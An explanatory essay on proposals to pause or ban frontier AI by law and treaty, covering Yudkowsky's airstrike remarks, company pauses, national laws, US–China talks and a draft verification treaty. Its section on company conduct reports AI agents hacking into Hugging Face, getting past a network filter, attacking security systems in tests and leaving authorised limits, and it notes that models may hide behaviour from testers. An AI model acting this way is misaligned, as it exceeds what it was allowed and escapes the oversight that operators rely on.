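# Enforcing an AI pause by law, and whether threats of force can be nonviolent

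## The proposal to stop frontier AI by law and the quarrel over force

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Since 2023, a number of researchers and campaigners have called for a pause in making these systems more capable, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. Some want a pause with no end date, which amounts to a ban. A few have added that governments would have to back the ban with military force. This started a continuing dispute over whether a ban could hold and whether the people proposing it are calling for violence.

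Most advocates of a ban fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. As far as anyone knows, no such system exists. When the quarrel began in March 2023, the frontier model was GPT-4, a language model from the American company OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a ban, has warned about AI for more than twenty years. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) used the example of Claude Mythos, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and its ability to find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. Yet he grants that current systems are not deadly on the scale he has in mind. He worries about how fast they are improving and about the prospect that AI will become good enough at AI research to produce its own successors.

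The argument that superintelligence would cause extinction starts from the fact that developers train AI systems rather than design them part by part. A training program adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, and no one can tell from those numbers what the system would pursue if it became far more capable. Yudkowsky concluded in TIME in March 2023 that the likely result is an AI that neither hates people nor cares about them, and that has other uses for their atoms. He did not expect it to stay inside computers, since laboratories already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. He also thought engineers could not learn from a failure and try again, because the first serious one would kill everyone. He called the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen" under present conditions.

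Others think parts of this argument are weak. A writer for Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, judged that the central thesis of the book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares set out the case "remains unproven" because the risk depends on questions that are still open. A harsher reply came in 2023 from Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which described the systems of the day as "stochastic parrots", the researcher Timnit Gebru's phrase for programs that recombine language without a mind behind it. It argued that the harms worth attention were those already happening, such as the jailing of innocent Black people after police relied on facial recognition. Its description of the technology has aged badly, but it is still true that nobody has ever seen a superintelligence. Much depends on how much warning there would be. If dangerous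 behaviour appears first in weaker systems, developers get some of the trial and error that Yudkowsky says they will be denied. He answers that methods which work on weaker systems would break on much stronger ones, and that a capable system may hide its behaviour from the people testing it. No experiment can settle this directly, because nobody has the kind of system in dispute.

Specialists hold a range of views between these positions. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5%. That is far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but much too high to suggest that the field regards the risk as fantasy. The survey measures opinion and is little evidence of how well anyone can forecast an unprecedented event.

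### Why enforcement starts with chips

Training repeats one small operation an enormous number of times. A fairly short program, written by humans, gives the system a piece of text, measures how far the system's guess about the next words is from the real ones, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next guess closer. Ordinary processors are far too slow for this arithmetic, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. They wire many GPUs together in one place because the chips must keep exchanging results. The linked chips form a GPU cluster, and the building that houses them is a datacenter.

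Frontier training's dependence on large clusters helps a government that wants to stop it, because a cluster is a physical thing that somebody has to buy, house and supply with electricity. Code and researchers are harder to control, since code can cross a border in seconds and researchers who lose one employer can find another. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* argues that if a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy its chips, and if a laboratory's founders lost their nerve, its staff would go elsewhere. Yudkowsky considers chips the scarce resource, rather than land, companies or clever people. He cites the $4.5 trillion market value of Nvidia, the leading seller, as a sign that customers want more chips than it can supply. His organisation's draft treaty would therefore gather the chips into a limited number of supervised datacenters.

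Programmers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power, so a fixed limit would permit more dangerous systems each year. Yudkowsky anticipated this in the TIME article and proposed lowering the limit over time. As the limit falls, though, it may catch more ordinary computing and require inspectors to find smaller installations. Chips make a ban on AI easier to enforce than a ban on ideas would be, but it is harder to say how long that will last.

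### The letter and the article

The campaign for a pause reached a wide public through the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from technology, dates the letter 22 March. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would oversee. On 29 March, as the press took up the letter, Kahn (2023) reported in *Fortune* that it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

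The request was mild in some respects. The signatories said they did not want to stop AI development in general, and they looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key actors. But they also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange such a pause quickly. A government moratorium is a legal order, backed by police and courts. The signatories did not say what should happen to a company that ignored the order, or to a country that never issued one.

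Yudkowsky's article appeared in TIME on 29 March. He had declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little, though he called a six-month moratorium better than none. He guessed that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years or more. He proposed a worldwide, indefinite halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armed forces. He considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, but said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters. States would shut down the large GPU clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, track every GPU sold and make immediate agreements to prevent the work from moving abroad.

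The sentence that people remember concerns what governments should do if intelligence services report that a country outside the treaty is building a GPU cluster. Yudkowsky wrote that they should fear a shooting conflict between nations less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". States would carry out any such strike. In the next paragraph he asked nuclear-armed allies to declare that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

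The trade publication DatacenterDynamics quoted the airstrike sentence in full. Futurism also quoted all of it, in two parts, but filed its report under the words "bomb datacenters", the kind of shorthand that Yudkowsky has complained about ever since. His complaint has some merit. An airstrike on a datacenter is a bombing, but the shorthand omits the state, the treaty and the condition, so it could equally describe an attack by a man with a truck bomb. Vice went further, saying that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research. His article does not propose this. Vice's headline, which said he thinks nuclear war is preferable to advanced AI, was much closer to what he had written about priorities.

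Vice also objected that if the United States bombed a datacenter in China, or China bombed one in Texas, the two nuclear powers would be at war. This objection does not depend on any misreading. Yudkowsky's plan assumes that both countries have joined the agreement and that the strike hits someone else, so he did not propose this scenario. But it would follow if he persuaded countries to be willing to strike before they had made the agreement, or if either the United States or China stayed out.

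The nuclear reading of the article came partly from Yudkowsky's own words. Before it was published, he had wondered on the podcast *Bankless* what a world that survived would look like, and how it could reach the point where the United States and China sign a treaty "whereby they would both use nuclear weapons against Russia" if Russia built too large a cluster. A commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* quotes the passage and reports that Yudkowsky later withdrew the nuclear part on the social network X. Another reader there objects that the remark was about the will to use such weapons, not a proposal to use them. This small disagreement resembles the larger quarrel, in which one side focuses on the act that a threat describes and the other on the condition attached to it.

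Yudkowsky answered his critics within two days, in notes now appended to the TIME text. He replied to the charge that he had called for violence by arguing that every law ultimately rests on force. He noted that people who defy a law go to jail, where guards may shoot those who try to escape, and that an effective treaty may require war or sanctions that starve families. He wrote that he had said so openly because he thought a writer should admit the harm a policy may cause, and he invited opponents to argue that the harm was too great. But he objected to calling force that a state uses under law "violence". He argued that in common usage, people who say they reject violence do not mean that nobody may punch a mugger who attacks them, or that all taxation should be banned.

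In the second note, he said he wanted the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons to stand. He had asked governments to accept the risk that a conventional strike would provoke nuclear retaliation, and he wanted the allies to go ahead even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate this way. He conceded that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and he called it extraordinary to declare an intention to strike a non-signatory. It was an "ultimate last resort", and he did not expect any government to adopt it. His later writing takes the same position, that diplomacy comes first and that if diplomacy fails, a conventional missile is enough.

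With these clarifications, the charge that he wanted nuclear strikes no longer holds, at least for the article. But a government that followed the proposal would still bomb a country that had broken no promise, knowing that the country might respond with nuclear weapons. Whether that is defensible depends heavily on whether the datacenter really could kill everyone, a premise the sceptics reject.

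A statement that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The institute lists 134,015 signatures, more than the earlier call for a six-month pause ever gathered. The quarrel over force resumed in April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and some commentators blamed the people who warn of extinction. Yudkowsky posted his essay on law and force on 13 April, partly to answer those commentators and partly to plead with anyone on his own side who might be tempted to imitate the attack.

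### Four questions

Much of the argument since 2023 has gone in circles because people use the word "violence" in several senses at once. Whether a conditional threat of force counts as violence is a question about what the word means, and answering it doesn't settle whether anyone should make the threat. In his own notes, Yudkowsky denies that his proposal is a call for violence, but he also says that threatening force without having to use it is "not very morally distinct" from using it. Someone who accepts both claims still has to decide whether the threat is justified.

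Whether the threat is justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how many people enforcement might kill, and whether something milder would work. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at nine in ten can disagree about the threat even if they agree about everything else.

Such estimates matter much less in law. A state that bombs a non-party needs a legal ground, and sincere alarm may not be one. Legality also does not settle whether force is right. Yudkowsky grants that a lawful use of force can be bad, and that one can make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery in the 1850s.

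Whether the threat would work depends on how governments behave. The allies might lose their resolve when they had to act. The country with the datacenter might doubt them from the start, or believe them and build underground.

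## Whether voluntary restraint or national law would be enough

Yudkowsky's case for a worldwide ban in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* depends on his claim that neither voluntary restraint by AI companies nor a few national laws would save anyone. If either were enough, nobody would need to threaten other countries. Yudkowsky expects that Google would fire and replace Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he announced that the work was too dangerous and tried to close his laboratory. He thinks closing the whole company would achieve no more, since its competitors would hire the staff and buy the chips.

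He thinks national law would not be enough because a superintelligence would kill people on the other side of the planet. If a product endangers only willing customers, he would leave the decision to them and the seller. Cigarette smoke also harms nearby bystanders, so cities and countries can each make their own rules and people can choose where to live. But if Iceland were the only country that allowed AI datacenters, a superintelligence built there could still kill everyone in the countries that had banned them.

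Yudkowsky argues that a partial shutdown of AI research would not save anyone. Activists who block a coal-fired power station can claim to have made the world slightly cooler, but he says that if 5% of AI research were shut down, everyone would still die, only a little later. He adds that the delay would be shorter than 5%, because research does not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

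The delay from a pause depends heavily on how much research it stops. As a rough calculation, suppose superintelligence is ten years away and the speed of progress grows with the square root of research effort. Removing 5% of the effort would then delay it by about three months, which hardly justifies a campaign, but removing half would delay it by about four years. The square root is an assumption, and nobody has measured the relationship. Still, the case against closing one laboratory looks much stronger than the case against a law in a country that houses a large share of the world's chips.

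The value of a four-year delay would depend on how people used it. Yudkowsky guessed in 2023 that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years, so for him a delay matters mainly if governments use it to agree on a ban. Someone who thinks engineers could solve the problem in five years would value the delay far more.

Some campaigners accept most of his argument but still see a use for starting small. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* sets out the strategy of a volunteer movement that wants a global halt to frontier AI until developers know how to build it safely and under democratic control. The group does not expect any country to pause alone, because companies and governments gain too much from being ahead. But it points out that treaties often start with a few countries and others join later, as with the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged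 the ozone layer. On this view, a local law is useful if it leads another country to join.

### Persuading people instead of compelling them

The best argument that persuasion would last longer than coercion is that a government convinced of the danger has a reason to keep a pause even when nobody is watching. If it stops only because others threaten it, it will start again when the threat weakens, so the others have to keep watching and threatening it. But persuasion has to reach everyone who could build the system, and then survive changes of president and chief executive.

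The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that AI systems must never do or that people must never use them for. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, started the call with two partner organisations and presented it at the United Nations that September. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The organisers wrote about losing "meaningful human control" and left out the word "extinction" because, they explained, most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a text that contained it.

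In the online discussion of the call, one reader welcomed this approach, arguing that people change their minds when they are allowed to speak first, and that a bare demand to ban the technology shuts them out. Another asked whether avoiding the topic of superintelligence would make the subject seem less serious. Both could be right. Some people who signed the milder text might have refused to sign a call for a ban, but their signatures are not evidence that they would support one.

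Coercion also depends on persuasion, because a treaty backed by force can't exist until somebody has persuaded the governments that would enforce it. Yudkowsky himself spends his time trying to persuade people, but he doubts that persuading engineers and executives one at a time would change the outcome.

### What the companies did

Anthropic supplied the clearest evidence for those doubts. In September 2023 it promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. On 24 February 2026 it replaced its safety policy with one that dropped the promise, as it was free to do. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its restraint now depends on how close its rivals are, which is how Yudkowsky expects a company in a race to behave.

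OpenAI's record in 2026 is more mixed. In July it tested the hacking skills of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. During the test, the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored some of this work under tighter controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it meant to release.

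OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place, and that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to start again. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time the company had halted parts of AI development over safety. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it had already suspended internal access to one model when staff saw failures that its tests had missed.

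These were pauses, but narrow ones. After the two weeks the company went back to smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that "the point is not to stop progress". The replacement argument applies when a firm closes, because its rivals can then buy the chips it would have bought. It does not cover this case, because the company kept its chips. Rivals gain time when a firm slows down and uses its chips for safety tests, but they get no extra chips.

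OpenAI used the delay to isolate risky programs from the internet and extend its monitoring, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used. It also tested whether its models would attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task. OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests and that its new model, Astra, never did. These results support the view that short delays help, although OpenAI designed and scored the tests itself.

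OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It said it would not resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and it gave no date. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Days later, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both decisions were OpenAI's own, and shelving a release would not by itself stop anyone from training a more capable model.

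People inside the industry have said they want something broader. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune described a letter from that time, signed by several leading safety experts, as a call for countries to coordinate the pace of development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for such coordination "across labs and across countries".

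In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. The chief executives readily promised evaluators, which any company can accept alone, but none promised to slow down while a rival kept going.

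The White House accord of 29 September did not change that. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and does not require a pause. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It has no end date because a company can leave whenever it likes.

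### What national laws can compel

Governments can slow a company without passing a law. OpenAI postponed its GPT-5.6 models by some weeks after the US government raised cybersecurity concerns, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. But this influence depends on the company's cooperation and on who is in office.

The European Union has firmer powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15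 million, whichever is higher. These powers could make a dangerous model very expensive to sell in Europe, but they would not stop a company from training the same model in Texas and using it there, which is the case Yudkowsky's argument is about.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The act mostly reveals what companies are doing without restricting it.

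A ban on building datacenters would come closer to a pause. Yudkowsky recalls being asked for his opinion by people drafting a national ban on new datacenters that would last until the United States had sensible regulations. He told them that a superintelligence could kill an American just as easily from a datacenter abroad. They later added a clause forbidding GPU exports to any country without similar rules. He says his words might have had some influence.

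The export clause addresses much of his objection. Chips that American companies could no longer install would otherwise go to foreign buyers. Under the clause, those buyers' countries would have to pass a similar law or find another supplier, so a national law would put pressure on other countries without any threat of force. But the ban would cover only new buildings. Companies could keep training in their existing datacenters and use more efficient programs to get more from the same chips, so the ban would limit AI only gradually.

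PauseAI goes further, arguing that the whole industry would pause if any one of three companies did: Nvidia, which designs virtually all the chips used for training; TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them; or ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines TSMC depends on. It wants to lobby these companies and the governments with leverage over them. PauseAI overstates the effect, since the chips already in datacenters would keep working. But one or two governments could do more through this supply chain than all the pledges so far have done.

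American export controls give some idea of how national law might work. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas datacenters that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the results. He said China could buy nothing better than Nvidia's second-tier H200 and was ordering few of those because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the supply chain gives Washington power over China for some years, but using that power also gives China a reason to stop depending on American-controlled supplies. Washington is using it to keep American laboratories ahead, which Bessent said was necessary.

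Campaigners often say that the public is on their side. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, a combined 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% preferred to speed it up. Both sponsors campaign for stricter rules, and neither result shows how many people would still agree if a pause cost them money or if their country had to threaten another to keep it. PauseAI also cites a figure that 86% of AI researchers believe the problem of controlling AI is real and important, but a researcher can believe that and still oppose a halt.

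### Washington, Beijing and the red lines

A worldwide ban would need the United States and China, and the two governments have begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said they held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, described the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the name refers to AI in general and doesn't mean that either government has accepted Yudkowsky's fears.

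Even the incident channel would depend on national law. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Yudkowsky's argument leaves out this benefit of the modest reporting laws. They protect nobody from a datacenter abroad, but a government needs to know what its own laboratories are doing before it can inform another. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, was less hopeful in the same report, judging that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

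Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and to keep it always under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management (A News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The two men parted on friendly terms, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

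Bessent said that both sides did agree, despite their rivalry, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but leaves companies free to make it more capable. It resembles some of the examples in the red-lines call, which include keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and requiring meaningful human control over weapons that kill. Those limits are probably the easiest to agree on, because neither government gives up its place in the race by accepting them. The call's examples also include a ban on systems that can significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. That would come much closer to Yudkowsky's concern, but one reader of the call pointed out that a laboratory could evade it by having a person approve each step without really checking it.

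The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an agreement with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Under its organisers' more cautious timetable, states would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February and define them more clearly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. By December, the organisers hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments to open them. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would still have been at the stage of treaty talks at the end of the year. Trump's speech in November makes it unlikely that the United States would join such talks soon, though other countries could start without it.

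The US–China dialogue has narrower aims. Before he left for Shenzhen, Bessent said it should prevent misunderstandings, share good methods of testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would require either country to stop training a model. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round.

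## How a treaty would be checked and enforced

The US–China incident channel resembles an early step in a plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full treaty text with a commentary on each article. Under the plan, the two countries could begin with hotlines and limited disclosures, then work up to a halt that might last for decades. The researchers concede that no government has the political will for it yet, and they describe their numbers as guesses. Nobody has run a system like this, so it can only be judged by examining its design for flaws.

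The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. They would have this power because the halt would not work without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not restrain others, someone in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

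Other states would join for security, under pressure from sanctions, or to keep their AI chips, since only members could own large numbers of them. Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, might not be able to sign because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory, but it could still accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

### Chips and thresholds

The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Members must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility declared to the technical body. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would not exceed this threshold by accident.

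Governments get 120 days to find these clusters, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, which they update every 90 days. They must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Owners keep their property. Large datacenters can stay where they are, while smaller owners use their chips remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because the paper's own appendix on finding chips allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

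Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the datacenter, and normally only members could buy them. Sales of the machines that make chips would need the consent of the whole council, even between members, because a country could otherwise join, build its own factories and leave.

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. This limit is a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, and training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about three times the limit. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must show its code and data to the technical body, use only approved techniques and wait for written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² operations need no permission. People may keep using models that existed before the treaty, but may not train them further with more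 than 10²³ operations.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but they limit the computing power used to train it because nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training. They set the limit low partly to allow for programs becoming more efficient.

Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips are doing. A datacenter training a new model looks much like one running a finished model, but chips exchange far more data during training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using this difference. For example, engineers could wire chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry the text that a finished model produces, but not the constant updates to the model that a large training run needs.

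They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, but they judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. Until those methods are ready, governments would have to rely on inspectors and cameras inside the buildings. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the draft requires the owner to switch them off.

### Research limits, inspections and the way out

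To stop better programs from undermining the limits on chips, the draft also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many sites, and into faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

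Each government would set penalties for its own researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work in the banned fields, track where they work now and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them sounds manageable, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

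Any member could request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the council approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But approval requires consensus, so as the text stands, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, gives the inspected country no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though no state has yet requested one.

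The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the technical body collects. It also obliges members to protect whistleblowers and to offer them and their families asylum. The two countries would therefore rely largely on spying and whistleblowers for assurance that the other was complying.

The treaty has no end date and contains no test for ending the halt. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in keeping AI under control and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Any amendment needs consensus in the council, so the halt continues if the two powers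 disagree about whether these conditions have been met.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers the opposite default. He surveyed earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found that none specifies when its purpose has been met. He recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

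A government that doubts the danger would find this much easier to sign. But Finke notes that under fixed terms in general, companies that expect the limits to lapse can spend the time preparing to race. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's guess of thirty years would see little use in a treaty that could end after five years because of a disagreement.

Finke proposes four months' notice for leaving early, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to build a frontier datacenter, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, and the departing country must give up or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment before it leaves. It's hard to imagine a great power doing that once it had decided to leave.

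### What members may do to violators

For violations short of an emergency, the draft starts with questions and negotiation. If the council finds a breach, it can impose closer monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures that include force.

Article XII sets out when a member may take such actions. The member needs credible evidence that a state or group, inside or outside the treaty, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to start. The action must be "necessary and proportionate". It may be a cyberattack that sabotages the work, the seizure of a chip cluster, or "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". The member may also disable specific facilities that directly serve the project. The commentary mentions narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort.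 The article does not mention nuclear weapons.

The article also restricts the attacker, which may not annex or permanently occupy territory, or use the action as a pretext for changing a government. The attacker must publicly name its targets and its conditions for stopping, and must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a loose standard. The other members promise not to retaliate or to treat the action as aggression. A country that never joined has not made that promise, and whether anyone could lawfully bomb it is a separate question.

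A member doesn't need the council's permission to strike. The council reviews each action afterwards, but again by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The definitions widen the article further, because the treaty presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A country that secretly trained a large translation model would therefore meet the same test as one trying to build something that could kill everyone. One reason for the presumption is that inspectors can't tell what a developer intends by examining its chips. But in practice the evidence for an attack would be how much computing somebody had done, and the link between that and extinction would rest on the presumption.

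This is broader than the airstrike sentence in Yudkowsky's TIME article, which concerned a datacenter in a country outside the agreement. Under the draft, members accept in advance that others may attack them, and a country that withdraws can still be attacked. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder. Critics of a bad strike could cite the text, but the most powerful members would still judge their own conduct.

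### A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips

Suppose a middle-sized member state hides 1,000 H100s in a warehouse. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes would reach the two main thresholds, and set target dates for bringing the clusters under supervision once the treaty starts.

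| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |

The warehouse could therefore complete a banned training run in 12 days. It could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, ten times as many as training DeepSeek-V3 took.

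Sales records are probably the best starting point. If a distributor sold the state 1,000 chips before the treaty and they aren't in the register, inspectors can ask where they are. Sales records don't help if the chips were smuggled. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so inspectors would be unlikely to notice a missing thousand. They rate surveillance of the black market as very useful for finding a cluster of this size, but only if agents have infiltrated the right smuggling network.

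A building with 1,000 H100 chips would be hard to detect from outside. Each chip draws 700 watts, so together they would need 0.7 megawatts, plus more for cooling. A factory next door could easily mask that power use. The paper relies on power monitoring only for sites of 10,000 chips or more, and it rates satellites as somewhat helpful at best for sites of 1,000.

The remaining way to discover a secret project is through the people who work on it. The project needs staff to install and repair the machines and to write the training code. Any of them might talk, especially if another country offers their family asylum. But a state can choose loyal staff, tell most of them that the work is harmless, and stop their families from leaving the country.

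Suppose a technician defects with photographs. A worried member asks the host for an explanation, and the host has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can order an inspection, and the host then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, foreign officials watch the site and may search vehicles leaving it. Even if the council approved the inspection immediately, the process could take about six days, half the time the cluster needs for a banned run.

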